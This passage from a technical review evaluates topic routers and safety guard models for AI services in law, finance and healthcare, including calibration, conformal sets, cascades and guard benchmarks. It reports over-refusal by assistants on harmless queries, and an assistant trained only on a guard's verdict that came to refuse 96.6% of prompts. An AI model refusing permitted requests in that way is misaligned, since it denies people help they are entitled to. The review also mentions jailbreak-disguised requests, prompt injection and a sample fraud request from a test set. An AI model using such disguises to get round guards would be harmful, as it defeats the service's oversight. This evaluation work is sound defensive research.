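$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{c} = \sigma\big(\alpha \operatorname{logit}(c) + \beta\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, the sigmoid. Temperature scaling can pull a confidence of 0.95 toward 0.5 but never below it, so it can't correct a model that is always more than 50% confident and usually wrong. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, and temperature scaling left an average gap of 28 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Platt scaling cut the gap to 6 points.

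Neither correction makes the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shen proves that any strictly increasing correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so an operator can accept only the same groups of answers as before. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, Platt scaling reduced the gap from 69 points to 3, but the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516). After the correction, nearly every answer had a confidence close to the model's 25.5% accuracy, which is about right on average but doesn't help an operator decide which answers to trust.

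All the models under 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and the largest models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. High accuracy didn't guarantee useful confidence scores. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509.

Shen tested knowledge questions and confidence scores that the models wrote out, so the results don't rule out thresholds for small routers. In Rafe and Das's test, the probabilities from Kev-9B and Nimble-9B separated in-scope from out-of-scope queries well, and even Kev-0.8B reached an AUROC of 0.761. But Shen's results are a good reason not to reject queries based on a confidence score that a 1-billion-parameter model writes after its answer.

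A correction may also stop working when the list of destinations grows. Kev-9B comes with a temperature that its developer fitted on questions with few options. With the 150 intents of CLINC150, it raised the average gap from 5 to 38 percentage points. An operator who adds many specialists should recheck the calibration and the threshold.

### What a guarantee covers

Selective classification is the study of models that may decline to answer. It measures coverage, the share of queries the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A threshold that gives 5% risk on test data may give a higher risk on new queries, partly because the operator picked it for doing well on the test data. A statistical guarantee of 5% risk therefore requires a lower risk on the test data.

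Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 10%, and the model answers all 200 test questions. If the operator fixed the threshold in advance, the model can make at most 12 mistakes. If the operator chose among 20 thresholds, a standard correction for testing several thresholds lowers the limit to 8 mistakes, or 4% of the answers.

Few small models pass such a test. Shen used 200 questions for each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and found no threshold that guaranteed a risk of at most 10% for any of them. Three combinations passed at 20%, and in two of those the model was already accurate enough to answer almost everything. The third, Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, passed largely because it rejected questions. Its error rate was 21.5% over all questions and 14.2% on the 43.6% that it answered.

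Guaranteeing a limit on risk can also make a good router reject many more queries. Rafe and Das required 90% confidence that the risk was at most 5%. This reduced Jev's coverage of in-scope queries from 93% to 53%. Its actual risk was only 0.9%, so much of the coverage was lost because the small sample required a stricter threshold to reach that confidence. No threshold met the requirement for Kev-9B or Nimble-9B.

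These guarantees cover only mistakes on in-scope queries. To limit false acceptances, an operator has to run a similar test on queries that the router should reject. If the router accepts none of about 300 such queries, the operator can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is at most 1%.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of one label, the router produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method, as den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, apply it to virtual assistants, works as follows:

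1. Take $n$ labeled in-scope queries that the classifier hasn't trained on, and calculate 1 minus the score of the right label for each.
2. Sort these values and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1) \times 0.95 \rceil$ as the cut-off. With 200 queries, this is the 191st smallest.
3. For a new query, include every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.2. A question about suing a hospital might score 0.55 for law, 0.40 for healthcare and 0.05 for finance, so the set would contain law and healthcare. The assistant can then ask whether the user wants legal or medical help. Den Hengst and colleagues route the query if the set has one label, ask a clarifying question if it has a few, and ask the user to rephrase or bring in a person if it has too many.

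With independent scores, the set can also be empty, which is a natural reason to reject the query. Because the set contains the right domain for at least 95% of in-scope queries, rejecting empty sets would falsely reject at most 5% of them. The guarantee does not limit false acceptances, because out-of-scope queries have no right domain.

The 95% is also an average over queries. If queries are split evenly among the three domains, the router could include the right domain for 99% of legal and financial queries but only 87% of medical ones and still meet the guarantee.

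These guarantees all assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Conformal prediction requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of the queries doesn't depend on their order. A new tax law, a viral post or an attacker who studies the router can break this assumption, and the guarantees no longer apply. The router's scores may look the same, so an operator needs to keep labeling samples of recent traffic and repeating the test.

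### Passing on uncertain queries

A router doesn't have to refuse every query that it is unsure about. It can send the doubtful ones to a larger model, known as a cascade, or to a person. If the small model alone has accuracy $A_1$ and passes on a share $e$ of queries, the accuracy of the cascade is

$$A = A_1 + e\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more accurate the larger model is on the queries it receives. A larger model with a better overall score adds nothing if it fails on the same difficult queries.

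Rafe and Das tested this with this-that-model-1.0, a 1.9-billion-parameter decision model adapted from a model that its developer had trained on CLINC150. It routed 86.3% of in-scope queries correctly on its own. When it passed its least confident 30% to Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose to 94.2%, the same as Gemma alone, at 37% of Gemma's cost. Kev-9B had no training on CLINC150 and had to pass 74% of its queries to Gemma to reach 94.0%, which cost almost as much as using Gemma for everything. So a cascade saves money only if the small model is confident about most of the queries it gets right.

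These cascades had no reject option, so they assigned every out-of-scope query to an intent. A gatekeeper needs that option. Based on WideMLP's results, the router could accept queries that score at least 0.99, reject those below 0.75, and pass the rest to a small language model that can also reject them.

With 10,000 queries and 5% to reject, the middle group would hold the 872 in-scope queries that the stricter threshold loses and the 90 unwanted queries that it stops, plus some misroutes. The second model would run on roughly a tenth of the traffic. If it got 90% of each kind right, it would recover about 785 in-scope queries and stop about 81 unwanted ones. It might do worse, because these queries are harder than average. It also couldn't correct mistakes outside the middle group, such as the 44 unwanted queries that WideMLP accepts with a score of 0.99 or more.

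Sending the middle group to human reviewers would mean about 960 reviews per 10,000 queries. That might suit a small legal clinic but not a service with a million users, and a reply the next day is no help with an urgent question about painkillers. Asking the user to clarify takes less work than human review when the system is unsure which of two supported domains a query belongs to.

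## Catching unsafe queries, including those on a supported topic

A rejection threshold won't stop a request for a brochure that hides a fraud from pensioners, because the router may correctly assign the query to finance with very high confidence. To reject the query, the system has to check for harm separately from topic.

### Two reasons to reject the same post

A router can reject an abusive post on GQR-Bench because of the abuse or merely because of the topic. Šléher and colleagues trained WideMLP only on legal, financial and medical queries, with no examples labeled as abuse. At its strictest threshold, it still rejected 91% of HateXplain and 94% of Jigsaw. But it also rejected 99% of the harmless general-knowledge questions, so it was evidently reacting to unfamiliar text.

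They conclude that an efficient classifier with a reject option can also catch unsafe queries. That is reasonable for abusive posts sent to a service with a narrow subject, but it doesn't follow for the brochure, which contains the kind of words that WideMLP learned to associate with finance.

An operator can separate the two reasons with the paired requests recommended earlier for a test set. Let $r_u$ be the share of unsafe finance requests that a router rejects and $r_s$ the share of ordinary ones. The difference $r_u - r_s$ measures how much the harm itself affects the decision. If a router rejects 98% of hateful posts, 8% of fraudulent finance requests and 6% of ordinary finance requests, the difference is only two points.

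### Harmful requests about law, finance and healthcare

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on harmful requests in the three domains that GQR-Bench covers. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and used GPT-4o to write harmful requests based on them. One request asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it makes the asset look safer than it is. The wording is polite, and a model that hasn't learned the term could easily fail to flag the request.

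Three language models from different companies labeled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category of harm or both called it harmless. The test set has 2,275 items, some of which pair a request with an answer. These are the F-measures for requests, with each guard's average on six general safety test sets for comparison:

| Guard | Finance | Healthcare | Law | All three | General test sets |
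|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 36.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 68.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 85.7 |

A general safety score poorly predicts how well a system catches these requests. ShieldGemma's score falls from 68.4 on general safety tests to 17.3 on these requests, while WildGuard does equally well on both. OpenAI's moderation service missed almost all unsafe requests.

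Because the F-measure combines precision with recall, it doesn't determine either one. If a guard has an F-measure of $F$ and raises no false alarms, its recall is

$$R = \frac{F}{2-F}$$

Llama Guard 3's score of 71.1 could therefore mean that it catches only 55% of harmful requests but never flags a harmless one, or that it catches every harmful request but 45% of its flags are wrong.

The ExpGuard model has an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same process as the test data. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialized data from its training, its score fell to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. The specialized data clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's style of writing harmful requests. The harmless requests came from a different process, which turned Wikipedia articles into instructions, so a model may also be able to tell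 the two kinds apart by style.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One request labeled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. This isn't always illegal, even according to the published explanation, and a finance specialist could reasonably answer the request. Experts checked only the finance labels, and those experts had worked in banking and co-written the paper.

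Choi and colleagues also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safety measures. Llama Guard 3 flagged some of the disguised requests more often than the plain ones. The researchers suggest that it was reacting to the jailbreaks' strange format. If so, it may find a plainly worded professional request harder to catch than one written in code.

GQR-Bench has no unsafe requests on supported topics, but its routers could be tested on such requests using the ExpGuard test set. Before running the test, an operator should check the labels and leave out any request they would let the service answer.

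### What Llama Guard missed, and what it was right to ignore

Šléher and colleagues ran two versions of Llama Guard 3 on the queries that a GQR-Bench router should reject. The table shows the percentage that each version flagged as unsafe:

| Reject set | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Should a guard flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 91.47 | 93.28 | Yes, if hateful |
| Jigsaw | 51.40 | 27.07 | Yes, if toxic |
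| OLID | 61.40 | 24.77 | Yes, if offensive |
| Slovak posts | 20.13 | 7.51 | Yes, if hateful |
| Danish posts | 12.77 | 5.17 | Yes, if offensive |
| Web Questions | 2.31 | 0.10 | No |
| Machine-learning questions | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |

The smaller model averages 34.21% and the larger one 22.56%, which Šléher and colleagues call surprisingly weak. But letting harmless questions through lowers a guard's average, so a perfect guard that flagged every post in the five abusive sets and none of the questions would score only 71.4%. The larger model flagged two of the 2,032 general-knowledge questions, which is an excellent false-alarm rate.

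The low rates on four of the abusive sets are more worrying, but they aren't clearly failures, because many of the posts may be harmless. The larger model flagged 17 of the 329 Danish posts. How serious a failure that is depends on how many of the posts are offensive, which a Danish speaker could determine by reading them.

The smaller model flagged over twice as much of OLID as the larger model did, but it also flagged 47 general-knowledge questions. Its higher rates may only mean that it flags more text of any kind, so they don't show that it is the better guard.

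The paper's figures for Llama Guard on in-scope queries are unusable. It reports that the 1B model correctly passed 34.21% of these queries as safe and the 8B model passed 22.56%. Both figures match the reject-set averages to two decimal places, so they are almost certainly a copying error. If they were correct, the 8B model would have flagged 77% of ordinary legal, financial and medical questions but almost no general-knowledge questions. The paper bases its claim that Llama Guard is poor at recognizing legitimate in-scope queries on these figures, so readers should disregard that claim.

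### NeMo Guardrails depends heavily on the model behind it

NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA toolkit introduced earlier, relies on another language model to make the decision. Šléher and colleagues tested it with three models that they had also tested as routers, so it is possible to compare the same model under two prompts:

| Model | As a router: in-scope accuracy | As a router: rejection accuracy | In NeMo: in-scope accepted | In NeMo: rejection accuracy |
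|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.37 | 99.82 | 91.80 | 42.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.66 | 88.00 | 99.04 | 20.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.70 | 87.85 | 72.57 | 88.11 |

(The paper's in-scope table calls the second model "Llama3.2:8B", presumably meaning Llama 3.1 8B.)

NeMo made the two Llama models much more permissive. For GPT-4o-mini, it barely changed rejection accuracy but lowered accuracy on in-scope queries by 23 points. That drop is worse than it looks, because a NeMo check only has to accept an in-scope query, whereas a router also has to choose the right domain.

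The prompt's focus on safety violations probably explains much of this. One of its eleven rules forbids sharing sensitive or personal information, which patients do when they describe symptoms to a doctor. That may be why GPT-4o-mini blocked more than a quarter of in-scope queries, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't break these refusals down by domain.

The safety question explains why Llama 3.1 8B let the harmless off-topic questions through, but it doesn't explain the other results. The rules forbid abusive language, yet the model blocked only 21% of HateXplain, compared with 93% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The rules also require English, yet the model blocked only 10% of the Danish posts and 27% of the Slovak ones. GPT-4o-mini blocked over 90% of both under the same rules. An operator who replaces the model behind NeMo should test the system again as if it were new.

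### Newer small guards

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial when the right decision depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The training data included pairs with similar wording, such as questions about how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat ordinary verbs as signs of unsafe text. To find controversial examples, the developers trained two models on different proportions of safe and unsafe text, then labeled text as controversial if the two models classified it differently.

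The report's headline averages for English prompts use whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator usually has to pick one mode, so the table also gives the average for each mode, calculated from the seven published F-measures:

| Guard | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode on each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
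| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

On the same sets, Llama Guard 3 8B averages 79.4, WildGuard 7B 85.8 and PolyGuard-Qwen 7B 87.0. In a single mode, the largest Qwen3Guard is roughly level with the best earlier guards. The smallest is more impressive because it comes within about a point of WildGuard with less than a tenth of the parameters.

One of the seven sets, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts, so its F-measures can be converted into detection rates. In strict mode, the 0.6B model caught 98% of the prompts and the two larger models caught 99%. In loose mode, the rates fell to 92% and 95%. These prompts are more blatant than the brochure example. The set also can't measure false alarms because it has no harmless prompts.

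The report shows precision and recall for a few test sets only in a chart, but its other figures indicate that strict mode lowers precision. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the 8B model's F-measure rises from 68.9 in strict mode to 82.8 in loose mode. Switching to loose mode can only remove flags, so recall can't have risen, and the improvement must have come from higher precision. By ToxicChat's labels, many of the extra flags in strict mode were therefore false alarms.

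False alarms matter more in real traffic than in most test sets, because few real queries are unsafe. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe queries and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 queries are unsafe, the guard catches 90 of them and refuses 198 safe ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary in-scope queries before deploying any guard.

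Choi and colleagues didn't include Qwen3Guard in their comparison, so it's unclear how well it catches specialized requests. Its categories include non-violent illegal acts and unethical acts, which could cover the brochure, but none is specifically for fraud. Newer guards include the compact model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which is aimed at jailbreaks, disguised text and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will read).

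### Unsafe text in other languages

A guard that works well in English may miss most harmful text in other languages. The Qwen Team tested several guards on RTP-LX, a collection for measuring toxicity detection across many languages. The figures are F-measures, and the last column is an average over 30 languages outside the ten that the report lists separately:

| Guard | English | 30 other languages |
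|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.9 |

WildGuard does very well in English and badly in other languages. Llama Guard 3 does nearly as badly in English as in the other languages, so its low rates on the Danish and Slovak posts may be due as much to the kind of abuse as to the language. Loose mode, which worked well on ToxicChat, nearly halves Qwen3Guard's score in the less common languages, so an operator might use strict mode for Slovak and loose mode for English. An average over 30 languages can hide a very low score in one of them, so a service with Danish users needs to test in Danish.

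The router can make up for a weak guard when abusive posts have nothing to do with the service. As a router, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 96% of the Danish posts and 98% of the Slovak ones. But if a harmful request in Danish is about a supported topic such as finance, a multilingual router may correctly accept it as on-topic, and a guard that works mainly in English may then pass it. If the service doesn't support Danish, a language check can reject such requests without checking for harm.

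### Harmless queries that sound dangerous

A guard that reacts to alarming words will refuse people who need help, such as someone who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal because a child has swallowed some. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a collection of about 16,000 queries that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, in 44 safety-related categories. They generated them in several steps:

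1. A language model extracts the people, places, objects and concepts from known toxic prompts, along with the relations between them.
2. A second model, the generator, uses these to write a query that sounds dangerous but is harmless.
3. A third model judges whether the query is really unsafe, and the generator uses its feedback in later attempts.
4. Several language models try to answer, and the query survives only if at least one refuses.
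5. A final model checks that the query is harmless and still likely to cause refusals.

People then reviewed queries for a test set of about 1,100. The researchers tested 29 assistants from early 2025 or earlier on this set, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging the answers. They counted full compliance and also a broader category that includes partial answers, which help with the harmless reading of a query and avoid the dangerous one.

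| Model | Complied | Complied or gave a safe partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.53 | 99.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.14 | 99.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.43 | 86.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.28 | 74.56 |

GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the queries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and refusal, so a small model isn't necessarily more likely to refuse these queries.

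The method discards every query that no model refuses, so these rates don't estimate refusals in ordinary traffic. One set of models refused 40% of the queries in *FalseReject*, compared with 12% in XSTest, an earlier handwritten collection. A model that answers everything would score 100% on compliance, so high compliance alone isn't enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general reasoning examples, and the resulting model gave useful answers to 97% of the *FalseReject* queries but handled only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench safely.

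Training can improve both safety and usefulness. After training on 12,000 of the reasoning examples and 1,300 *FalseReject* examples, the model handled all AdvBench requests safely and gave useful answers to all *FalseReject* queries. With ordinary instruction data in place of the reasoning examples, adding *FalseReject* raised the share of useful answers to these queries from 57% to 99%. On difficult queries from OR-Bench, a separate collection, the share rose only from 45% to 65%. The near-perfect results therefore partly reflect the similarity between the training and test queries.

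The Qwen Team's later training experiment shows that rewarding an assistant only for satisfying a guard model can make it refuse far more often. They trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward, and its refusal rate on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%. WildGuard judged 98.1% of the resulting answers safe, while a larger language model judged 86.5% safe.

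A gatekeeper has to accept or reject a whole query, even one with both a harmless and a harmful reading. If the specialist behind it is good at giving safe partial answers, the gatekeeper can let ambiguous queries through and reject only the clearly unsafe ones. The system could pass queries that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" to the specialist with a note to be careful.

### Sending only the hard cases to a larger guard

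Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, build a cascade from two guards, but they choose which queries to pass on in a different way from the cascades in the previous section. They argue that the small guard's uncertainty is a poor signal because the larger guard may be wrong about the same query. SafeRoute instead tries to predict when the larger guard would correct a mistake:

1. Run both guards on labeled examples.
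2. Mark an example as hard if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right. Mark every other example as easy.
3. Train a small neural network to recognize hard examples from the small guard's internal representation of the text.
4. For a new query, run the small guard and this network, and call the large guard only if the network's score is high enough.

Hard examples are rare, so the researchers added seven paraphrases of each training example.

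On WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and answers, the F-measure was 0.67 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.71 for the 8B version. With perfect decisions about when to call the larger guard, the system would reach 0.81 and use that guard's verdict for only 5% of the items. It would beat the larger guard alone because each model gets some items right that the other gets wrong. This score is an upper limit, because making those decisions perfectly requires the correct answers in advance.

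The trained network is much less accurate. Its F-measure for identifying hard examples averaged 0.50 across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty. A score of 0.50 could mean that the network misses half of the hard cases and that half of its calls to the larger guard are unnecessary. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the uncertainty rule scored 0.42, higher than the network's 0.35.

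Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much these mistakes can cost:

$$R_{\text{SafeRoute}} \le R_{\text{ideal}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice of guard})}$$

Here $R$ is the average prediction loss, and $M$ measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. Because of the square root, reducing wrong choices from 4% to 1% only halves the second term. The bound shows that better choices bring the system closer to the ideal, but it doesn't give a particular system's accuracy.

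The time saved depends on how often the system calls the larger guard. On the GQR-Bench machine, the small guard took 42 milliseconds per query and the large one took 83. If a share $e$ of queries goes to the large guard, the average time is about $42 + 83e$ milliseconds, ignoring the time the tiny network takes. If 5% of queries go to the large guard, the average is about 46 milliseconds. If more than about half do, running only the large guard would be faster.

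SafeRoute can't catch a harmful request that both guards miss. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F-measure of 74.3 on the specialized finance requests, so sending it the brochure request may not help. For a financial service, the larger guard should be able to detect harmful financial requests, and the network's training examples should include them.

### Three ways to build the system

The main choices are a router with one reject label, a router that reports topic and safety separately, and a router paired with a guard. They should handle four example queries as follows:

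| Query | One reject label | Separate answers from one router | Router and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to roast a chicken | Reject | Off-topic, safe | Router rejects |
| A post full of slurs | Reject | Off-topic, unsafe | Both reject |
| The fraudulent brochure | Probably sent to finance | Finance, unsafe, if the router recognizes the harm | Sent to finance unless the guard recognizes the harm |
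| A tenant who quotes a neighbor's slur and asks if it was a crime | Law, unless the slur triggers a rejection | Law, safe, with the same risk | Law, unless the guard flags the slur |

A single reject label is the simplest design, and it may be enough when the specialists can refuse harmful requests themselves and can only write text.

Separate answers for topic and safety add little computation because the same model gives both. In principle, two fields work better than a flat list that adds "unsafe" to the other labels. The post full of slurs is both off-topic and unsafe, but with a flat list the router can give it only one of those labels. Like the fifth label discussed earlier, this design remains untested on GQR-Bench.

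An operator can replace a separate guard without changing the router, and the guard can also check the specialist's answer. On the ExpGuard test, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F-measure of 84.2 for answers and 71.1 for requests, while WildGuard had 77.4 for answers and 84.4 for requests. The guard should receive the request along with the answer, since a finished brochure for a fake fund would look like ordinary marketing on its own.

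One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer as the specialist writes it. In a test on unsafe answers without written reasoning, about 86% of the time it first flagged the answer in the same sentence that human annotators had marked. This could stop a harmful answer partway through, but it can't undo an action that the specialist has already taken with a tool.

Because no study has compared the three designs on the same queries, an operator has to measure what a guard adds on the queries that the existing router accepts. Suppose the router accepts 60 harmful finance requests and 9,000 legitimate queries, and the guard catches 40 of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 90 (1%) of the legitimate queries. Adding the guard is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is more than 2.25 times (90/40) as bad as refusing a legitimate one. That is probably true of requests for help with pension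 fraud, but probably not of requests for a rude joke about a bank.
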